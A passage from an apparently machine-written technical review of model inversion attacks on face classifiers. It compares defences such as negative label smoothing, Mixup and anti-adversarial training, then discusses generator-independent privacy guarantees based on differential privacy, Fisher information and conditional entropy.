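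An attack starts from random faces, nearly all of which match no one in the classifier's training data. An undefended classifier gives high confidence in the target person only for faces close to that person's, so rising confidence guides the search towards the right face. A defended classifier can also give high confidence for faces far from the target's. The attacker's loss then becomes very small, the gradient shrinks and the search stops at the wrong face.

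Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of each of the three defences, with similar accuracy on real photographs. Within each defence, versions that were more confident about strangers were harder to invert, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

To test whether the confidence itself was responsible, they used temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for two people are 20 and 0, the first person's probability is almost exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient is about two billionths. With T = 10, the scores become 2 and 0, the probability falls to 0.88 and the gradient rises to about 0.012. The classifier's accuracy stays the same because the same person still has the highest score.

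Raising T from 4 to 35 lowered confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose to 84%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 24% in the introduction and 29% in the detailed results. The lower figure might be for the model before any scaling, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The difference is small compared with the rise to 84%. In the opposite test, making an undefended classifier overconfident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

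The attack could recover without the defender's cooperation, because a white-box attacker can simply divide the scores by T. The private information was therefore still in the classifier, and overconfidence had only made it harder to find.

PPA optimises a loss on normalised scores, which complicates the explanation. If the normalisation divides the scores by their total size, dividing them all by T first does not change this loss. Temperature would then mainly affect the choice of starting points and the final selection, which use probabilities. The experiment would still show that overconfidence protects the classifier, but fading gradients might not be the main reason.

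False certainty also doesn't explain every defence. Confidence on strangers' faces was only 0.48 with TL-DMI and 0.35 with Trap-MID. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces, reduced that confidence from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%. Most of BiDO's protection must therefore come from something other than false certainty.

Negative label smoothing does the most harm in systems that have to reject strangers, such as access control. Zhang and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each classifier that accepted 95% of the people it was trained to recognise. At that threshold, the undefended classifier accepted 19% of strangers, while the one with negative label smoothing accepted 98%.

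### Does Mixup work?

Zhang and colleagues suggest Mixup as a cheaper alternative. Mixup is a common training technique that blends two photographs and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  and  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7, the classifier should give 70% to the first person and 30% to the second. On FaceScrub, Mixup lowered PPA's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% and the classifier's accuracy on real photographs by 1.75 points. Attack accuracy was lowest with Mixup in seven of eight tests, and the classifier's confidence about strangers fell to 0.27. Softening the labels without blending the images gave no protection (attack accuracy was 86.27%), so the blending seems essential.

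However, the attacks in these tests used their default loss. When Smith and colleagues adapted PPA, its accuracy against Mixup rose from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub and from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA. The FaceScrub result was only 6 points below the attack's accuracy against the undefended classifier.

The two papers used different amounts of mixing. Both drew λ from a symmetric beta distribution with parameter α, which Zhang and colleagues set to 2.5 on FaceScrub and Smith and colleagues set to 0.4. With α = 2.5, about 75% of the blends contain at least a quarter of each photograph. With α = 0.4, only about 29% do, and most of the others look much like ordinary photographs. The lighter mixing could explain why even standard PPA did so much better in Smith and colleagues' paper.

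Nobody appears to have tried the adapted attack on the stronger version, so it hasn't directly refuted the 10.93% result. But Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup makes the attacker's gradients smaller, and a better loss and larger steps can overcome that kind of obstacle. Until someone runs that test, 10.93% is better read as a measure of how well one attack worked than of how much private information the classifier reveals.

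### Robustness as a predictor of leakage

If attack scores depend so much on tuning, a defender would benefit from a measure that requires no inversion attack. One candidate is adversarial robustness. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of photographs it still classifies correctly after the most damaging possible change of up to ε to each pixel.

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) argues that inversion succeeds when a classifier relies on robust features that people can also see, such as the shape of a nose. Classifiers can also use predictive patterns that are invisible and easily disturbed. An attacker who recovers these patterns learns nothing recognisable about the face. On this view, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work because they accidentally push the classifier towards such patterns.

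For BiDO, measurements by Torp and colleagues do not support the usual explanation of these defences, which is that they reduce how much the classifier's features depend on the training images. They measured that dependence with the statistic that BiDO penalises, and it was slightly higher with BiDO than without a defence. When they changed BiDO's settings so that the statistic fell, from about 74 to between 1 and 9 at three of the four layers, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%.

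In a second experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each photograph before training. PPA still reached 59.2%, compared with 63.4% against an undefended classifier of similar accuracy. They take this as evidence against the usual explanation, but each photograph kept about 1,100 pixels, as many as a 33-by-33 thumbnail, which can be enough to recognise someone. The generator can then fill in plausible versions of the details the classifier never saw.

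Classifiers trained on randomly shuffled names memorised 99.6% of their training labels, yet the attack failed. This result is weaker than it sounds because each shuffled "person" is a mixture of many people, so there is no single face to recover.

The evidence for robustness itself is better. Across 18 classifiers with MID, BiDO, TL-DMI or no defence, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy at three values of ε together predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average error was about 4 percentage points. Eighteen models are few for a formula with four predictors, though the result held in 56 variations of the analysis. The relationship didn't hold for defences that interfere with gradients, such as negative label smoothing and Trap-MID.

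To test cause and effect, Torp and colleagues introduced anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT. It changes a photograph of Alice invisibly until the classifier leans towards Bob, then trains the classifier to answer "Bob":

min over θ of [ L(x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(x + δ, y′) ]

In this formula, y is Alice, y′ is Bob, δ is the invisible change, and the constant λ sets how much the second goal counts. The classifier thus learns to use the invisible pattern. Half of ten classifiers were randomly chosen for this treatment, and attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is strong evidence that invisible features can protect a classifier, but it doesn't prove that the older defences work the same way. When Zhang and colleagues trained AT-AT models themselves, PPA reached 20.7% on FaceScrub, and on one CelebA classifier AT-AT lowered attack accuracy only from 65.1% to 56.4%.

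AT-AT made its main FaceScrub classifier extremely fragile. Changes of 0.00001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered its accuracy to 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for an undefended model. This may matter less in practice, because an ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than about 0.004. The undefended model's accuracy also fell to 12.2% after changes of 0.0025. The robustness figures are therefore more useful for showing which features a classifier relies on than for estimating the extra danger to a deployed system.

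### Why robustness did better than alignment

Smith and colleagues tested whether robustness also predicts leakage for the defences that hadn't followed the pattern. They fitted a formula to 16 classifiers with MID, BiDO, TL-DMI or no defence and applied it to 32 others, including some trained with negative label smoothing, Trap-MID and Mixup. The pseudo-R² on the new classifiers was 0.598 with standard PPA and the usual evaluator, and 0.740 with the strongest PPA attack and the second evaluator, where the typical error was still about 16 percentage points.

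They also tried the alignment score from *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, which measures how much of the target's gradient lies along the generator's manifold. On the same 32 classifiers with standard PPA, its pseudo-R² was 0.085, compared with 0.598 for the robustness formula.

For two of the FaceScrub classifiers, the alignment score was a poor guide to robustness. Negative label smoothing scored 0.216, above the undefended classifier's 0.144, yet standard PPA reached only 10.5%. Its gradients visibly traced eyes and mouths, and the adapted attack could use them. Trap-MID had the lowest score in the test, 0.011, but the adapted attack reached 87.3%. Alignment describes the gradients along the path of one attack, so it changes with the generator, the loss and the point the search has reached, whereas robustness depends only on the classifier.

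Smith and colleagues also propose a geometric reason robustness might matter. The gradients of a robust classifier tend to follow meaningful changes in a face. Any generator that can produce those changes will preserve most of the gradient, whatever its architecture. The defender wouldn't need to know which face generator the attacker has, as long as it is reasonably good.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to alignment, which was a single number based on a small sample from each attack, while the robustness formula had four predictors. One of these, ordinary accuracy, may account for much of the formula's predictive power. Torp and colleagues found that it added almost nothing, but it had by far the largest coefficient in Smith and colleagues' fit to the adapted attacks with the usual evaluator. The 32 classifiers include some that recognised fewer than 60% of real CelebA photographs, and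 a classifier that has learned little about the people in its training data usually leaks little about them. The paper doesn't report how well ordinary accuracy alone predicts leakage.

Defences with similar robustness can also differ greatly in how well they resist inversion. On FaceScrub, TL-DMI and Trap-MID had nearly the same robust accuracy at every ε, but the strongest PPA attack reached 45.9% against one and 87.3% against the other. A defender could use robustness as an early warning that a classifier may be easy to invert, but would still need to attack the classifier to check.

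### One StyleGAN and mostly faces

Every attack in Smith and colleagues' experiments used the same StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ. They showed that leakage depends heavily on the loss and step size, but they did not show how it changes with the generator. Torp and colleagues added a set of dog photographs, with a StyleGAN trained on dogs, but their robustness formula also rests on attacks on celebrity faces. Neither paper tested a diffusion attack.

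Some defences have been tested against more than one kind of generator, as the early tests of Trap-MID and MIDRE included small GANs at 64 by 64 pixels. However, the resolution, the loss and often the target classifier changed along with the generator. For example, Trap-MID held PLG-MI to 6.2% on CelebA, while PPA reached 53.9% against it in Zhang and colleagues' tests, also on CelebA. The StyleGAN may have been unable to reproduce the trigger, but PPA's different loss could also explain the difference.

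Testing these defences against a diffusion attack such as Diff-MI would also be useful, because the target's gradient does not pass through a generator. A classifier that relies on invisible patterns might resist this attack especially well, or the diffusion model's bias toward plausible faces might remove those patterns as a generator does. The cross-generator test proposed for Crafter would also need less computation here, because these defences train each classifier once instead of altering every image.

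## Guarantees that hold for every generator

A defender can guarantee some protection without knowing the attacker's generator by limiting how much information leaves the device or the training run. Any generator can use only the released data and what the attacker already knew. These guarantees usually require added noise, and most of them set a minimum pixel error for the reconstruction, which doesn't ensure that the face is unrecognisable.

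### What a generator can't add

Let X be the private image, F the released features and X̂ the reconstruction. The attacker trained the generator and drew the starting codes without seeing X, so X̂ depends on X only through F. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; F)

where I is mutual information, measured here in bits. A StyleGAN can add convincing eyelashes, but it can match the real ones only as well as the features and general knowledge of faces allow. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, prove a version for trained models. Their attacker sees the model's parameters after every training step and knows every other training record.

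The inequality covers only what was released, so the defender has to count everything released. Five protected versions of one photograph are a larger release than one version. If the attacker also has leaked photographs of the same person, these count as prior knowledge.

An attacker who already knows what typical inputs look like can need very little leaked information to reconstruct one. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, averaged all the handwritten digits with the same label in the MNIST dataset. For digits such as 0, 1 and 7, the average looked surprisingly like the individual images. An attacker who learns only the label, about 3.3 bits, can therefore produce a fair copy of such a digit, and a server that classifies digits has to learn the label anyway. Averaging fails for cats in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small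 photographs, because cats vary too much.

### From bits to correct guesses

Fano's inequality converts a limit on how many bits the features reveal about identity into a limit on the attacker's chance of identifying the person. Suppose 1,000 people are equally likely, so the attacker starts with log₂1000 ≈ 9.97 bits of uncertainty. Let I be the number of bits the features reveal about identity, and let p be the attacker's chance of naming the right person.

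Someone who knows the attacker's guess needs at most 1 more bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, they need at most another log₂1000 bits to learn who the person is. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed this total:

log₂1000 − I ≤ 1 + (1 − p) · log₂1000

Rearranging gives

p ≤ (I + 1) / log₂1000

With 2 bits released, the limit is 3/9.97, or about 30%, for any generator.

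This version of the bound is loose. It allows a 10% success rate even when no information is released, though blind guessing succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Keeping the exact terms gives 0.1% for no bits and 28.7% for 2 bits. A release can reach the 28.7% bound by naming the right person 28.7% of the time and a random other person otherwise. A different 2-bit release might say which quarter of the staff list the person is in, and the attacker would then succeed only 0.4% of the time, so the number of bits limits the risk but doesn't determine it.

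The same inequality can also give a minimum for the leak, based on an attack's accuracy. If about 1,000 people were equally likely, the WGAN attack's 8.59% accuracy against Crafter at β = 1 means that the protected features revealed at least 0.4 bits about identity. The 17.97% accuracy of the classifier trained on named features raises that minimum to 1.1 bits. A better attack could raise it again, but no number of attacks can establish the maximum leak, which is necessary for a guarantee.

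### Why the leak is hard to measure

Mutual information is hard to use with deterministic encoders because it does not measure how difficult inversion is. If no two images produce the same features, the features determine the image, and the mutual information is as large as possible (infinite for continuous pixel values). Dividing every feature by a million does not change the mutual information.

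Noise makes the quantity finite. For a single normally distributed feature with variance 1, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, the information that gets through is

½ · log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

This is 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 10 bits for σ = 0.001. A real encoder has thousands of features whose joint distribution nobody knows, so it has no such formula.

One common approach trains another network to estimate the answer. A critic T learns to give high scores to an image paired with its own features f and low scores to the same image paired with another image's features f′. Measured in natural units (nats, each about 1.44 bits), the information satisfies

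I(X; F) ≥ E[T(x, f)] − log E[exp T(x, f′)]

The critic gives a lower bound on the leak, but a defender needs an upper bound. If the critic misses a pattern, its estimate will be small, even though a critic with another architecture might detect the pattern and give a large estimate. The defender therefore no longer has to guess the attacker's generator, but does have to guess whether the critic is good enough.

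### Differential privacy and the best blind guess

Differential privacy avoids this estimate by fixing the noise in advance. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each training example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients at every step. One photograph can then change the finished model only slightly.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, worked out what this means for reconstruction. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the finished model and every training record except the target Z. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R on the model θ,

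P[ ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η ] ≤ γ

where ℓ is the reconstruction error, η is the error that counts as success, and the attacker knows the distribution from which Z comes. Let κ be the success rate of the best blind guess, made without seeing the model. With ε-differential privacy,

γ = κ · e^ε

If the developer had trained on some fixed record instead of Z, the model would contain no information about Z, and no attack could succeed with probability greater than κ. Replacing that record with Z multiplies the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most e^ε.

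If the attacker has to pick one of 1,000 equally likely people, κ is 0.001. The limit on the attacker's success rate is then 0.27% at ε = 1 and 15% at ε = 5. By ε = 7 it exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. If a blind guess succeeds one time in a million, the limit is 0.3% even at ε = 8.

DP-SGD usually satisfies weaker versions of differential privacy. One of these, Rényi differential privacy, limits an average of the probability ratio raised to a power α. The limit then becomes

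γ = (κ · e^ε)^((α−1)/α)

With α = 2 and ε = 1, the attacker choosing among 1,000 people could succeed at most 5.2% of the time. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, argue that existing methods for converting privacy parameters into risks are too pessimistic and inconsistent. They derive one form of bound that works for any level of blind-guess success, including the worst case. Other work, such as *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), has also tightened the bounds.

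The attacker's generator affects the guarantee through κ. Suppose the attacker knows only that a 784-pixel image lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and success means getting within 0.5 of it. A blind guess then succeeds with probability at most 0.5⁷⁸⁴, and the guarantee still limits the attacker's success for ε up to 543. An attacker with a face generator knows far more. If the defender estimates κ by sampling from their own generator, the guarantee again depends on how good that generator is.

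Differential privacy is also harder to apply to class inversion, because it normally protects one photograph at a time. Balle and colleagues point out that attacks on a class recover aggregate information, not individual records. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so protecting each one with ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 20 for the whole set. Strong protection for the whole person isn't possible in a face recogniser, because a model that would come out nearly the same without any of Alice's photographs can't have learned to recognise her.

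Differential privacy also conflicts with usefulness in split inference. It would require any two photographs to produce nearly indistinguishable features, but the server has to tell them apart. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoding can't make features strongly indistinguishable and still be useful.

### Fisher information and the attacker's prior

A weaker promise is that the attacker's reconstruction will have a large squared error. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of a release responds to a small change in the private data. If a device adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to an encoder's features, the Fisher information matrix is

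𝓘(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

where J is the encoder's Jacobian. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, used the classical Cramér–Rao bound to limit attacks on trained models:

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ d / Tr(𝓘(x))

Here d is the number of pixel values and Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. A similar bound follows from Rényi differential privacy. For a value between 0 and 100, such as an age, ε = 2 leaves a typical error of at least 20.

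Both formulas apply only to unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions average to the true image, whatever that image is. An attacker with a generator is biased by design, since the generator returns a plausible face even when the noisy features don't match one.

Suppose the private value is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the device releases it with added noise of variance 9. The Fisher information is 1/9, so the unbiased bound on the attacker's error is 9. But an attacker who ignores the release and always answers 0 has an error of 1. Guo and colleagues give a general formula with terms for bias, but those terms depend on the attack, so a defender can't calculate them in advance. When they ran a real attack, the error for some images was below the unbiased bound, and they suggest that bias was the cause.

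Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, add the attacker's prior with a Bayesian result called the van Trees inequality:

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ d / ( E[Tr(𝓘(x))] + Tr(S) )

S is the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ, where s(x) is the gradient of the log density of images. S is large when the attacker can predict the image well before seeing any features. In the example S = 1, so the bound is 1/(1/9 + 1) = 0.9. An attacker who multiplies the release by 0.1 achieves exactly this error. The release therefore lowers the best possible error from 1 to 0.9, which is much more realistic than a guarantee of 9.

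For photographs, S is unknown, and the defender has to estimate it from examples. If the estimate understates what attackers know, the bound is too high. Maeng and colleagues had to add noise to the images themselves to make the estimate stable. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the bound held in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 violated the bound.

With added noise, the guarantee also applies to error measured against the noisy photograph instead of the clean one. An attacker who recovered the clean photograph perfectly would still have a squared error of about 0.0625 against a copy with noise of standard deviation 0.25. A guaranteed minimum error below 0.0625 therefore doesn't rule out perfect recovery of the clean photograph.

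Hwang and colleagues improve the formula by treating each direction separately:

E‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ (1/d) · Tr( (E[𝓘(x)] + S)⁻¹ )

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, each with prior information of 1, and the encoder reveals the first precisely (Fisher information 100) and the second not at all. The older bound is 2/102, about 0.02. The new bound is (1/101 + 1)/2, about 0.5, because it accounts for the attacker still having to guess the second number.

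This version can also cover encoders without noise, as long as they consistently discard some directions of the image. The bound is zero where they discard none, which could easily happen with the Crafter encoder that turns 12,288 pixel values into 16,384 features.

Hwang and colleagues estimate S with a ready-made diffusion model, so the calculation still uses a generative model, but to estimate what the attacker knows rather than to imitate the attack. The guarantee covers every architecture if that estimate is right, but a consistency check still found some errors, though fewer than with the earlier method. The noise-free version also treats directions weaker than a cut-off as discarded. Attacks violated the bounds when the cut-off was 1% of the strongest direction, so Hwang and colleagues chose 0.01%, which worked in their tests. Only a cut-off of zero is strictly safe, and it gave very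 loose bounds.

### Conditional entropy in split inference

Another way to bound the error is to ask how much uncertainty about the image remains once the attacker has the features. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, show that every attack satisfies

E‖X̂ − X‖² / d ≥ (1/2πe) · exp( 2H(X|F) / d )

where H(X|F) is the remaining uncertainty in nats. The formula follows from the fact that, among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution is the most uncertain. A lot of remaining uncertainty is therefore possible only if the variance, and so the attacker's error, is large. The prior needs no separate term, because H(X|F) already describes an attacker who knows the whole distribution of images.

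To use the formula, a defender needs H(X|F) = H(X) − I(X; F). Xia and colleagues add normal noise to the features and sort the noise-free features into clusters. The leak is then at most

Σᵢ πᵢ · [ −log πᵢ + ½ log( |Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ| ) ]

where πᵢ is the share of images in cluster i, Σᵢ the spread of its features, Σₚ the spread of the noise, and the bars denote determinants. The first part counts what the cluster reveals, and the second counts what gets through the noise within it. The training method lowers this total, so it needs no simulated attacker.

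The paper assumes that the features within each cluster follow a normal distribution. The limit holds even if they don't, as long as the clusters' shares and spreads are correct, because a normal distribution then gives the largest possible leak. But the defender has to estimate the shares and spreads from a sample. A bigger problem is that Xia and colleagues replace H(X), which they call intractable, with a constant. Their score can therefore rank two encoders on the same data, but it doesn't give a numerical guarantee on the error.

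Bourne and Allison supply that missing number for models trained with DP-SGD. They calculate the maximum leak from the noise level and how often training samples each record, so the network's architecture doesn't matter. To estimate the uncertainty of the images, they place a small normal distribution around each example in a sample and calculate the entropy of the mixture. This tends to underestimate the entropy, which is the safe direction, and they also subtract a margin to reach 95% confidence.

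These guarantees also let the defender choose how to measure error, which matters because pixel error is a poor guide to identity. Suppose the features of an image with 12,288 pixel values reveal 2 more bits, both about who the person is. The entropy bound on pixel error falls by only 0.02%, but Fano's inequality allows the attacker to name the right person among 1,000 almost 29% of the time. Error measured on the features of a fixed network can better match the differences people notice. Bourne and Allison measure it this way with LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference.

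Their guarantee holds on average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people much better than average. It also assumes that training records are independent, which is doubtful when a dataset contains many photographs of the same person.

### What the guarantees cost

The papers report these accuracies at useful strengths. Maeng and colleagues measure strength by the unbiased error bound. Bourne and Allison measure it by the smallest possible typical error, as a share of the error from guessing the average image.

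| Method and source | Setting | Strength | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi privacy, Guo and colleagues | Training on MNIST | Unbiased bound of 1 | not reported | 95% |
| Rényi privacy, Guo and colleagues | Training on CIFAR-10 | Unbiased bound of 1 | not reported | 55% |
| Fisher information, Maeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 features after the first layer | 10 | 92.7% | 74.4% |
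| Fisher information, Maeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 features after the first layer | 100 | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| Fisher information, Maeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 features from a late layer | 10 | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Conditional entropy, Xia and colleagues | FaceScrub features | No numerical guarantee | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Entropy and leakage, Bourne and Allison | Training on CelebA, ε = 16 | 0.513 | about 97% | 96.1% |

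The strengths of these guarantees aren't comparable between papers. Guo and colleagues treat an error of 1 as perfect privacy for pixel values between 0 and 1, yet guessing mid-grey for every pixel gives an error of at most 0.25. Their reported accuracies therefore show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't constrain attackers who have a prior.

In Maeng and colleagues' results, the accuracy lost to protection depends heavily on where the network is split. Early features contain so much of the image that hiding it takes a lot of noise. With the split after the first layer, adding the noise without adapting the network reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing. The figures in the table come from networks that compress the features and are trained with the noise. Protecting late features reduces accuracy very little, but the phone then has to run most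 of the network.

In the same setting, with an unbiased error bound of 0.01, accuracy was 87.5% with Fisher-based noise and 33% with differential privacy. The paper's formula for the differential privacy noise gives a standard deviation where the standard result gives a variance, so the exact gap may be off.

On FaceScrub, adding Xia and colleagues' method to a defence that uses noise and adversarial training raised a GAN-based attack's squared error from 0.0158 to 0.0231 without lowering accuracy. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a test against one attack.

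Bourne and Allison's result is the most encouraging because it holds at ε = 16, well into the range practitioners call weak. At that setting, no attack can reduce the typical pixel error below about half the error from guessing the average image. When they ran an attack, its mean error stayed above the bound.

By contrast, Crafter's ε-perceptual inversion indistinguishability needs no added noise but covers only one attack with one generator. The Fisher and entropy bounds can't simply replace it, because calculating them requires knowing how the features vary for a given photograph, and Crafter produces its features through a long random optimisation.

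A defender could get around that by adding Gaussian noise to Crafter's finished features, which would limit the total information leaked regardless of what Crafter had done before. By the simplest formula, which ignores correlations between features, limiting the leak from 16,384 features of equal variance to 2 bits in total would require noise with a standard deviation about 77 times that of the features. The features would then be almost useless to the server. Limiting only the information about identity should take much less noise, but calculating how much brings back the problem of estimating what a deep network reveals.
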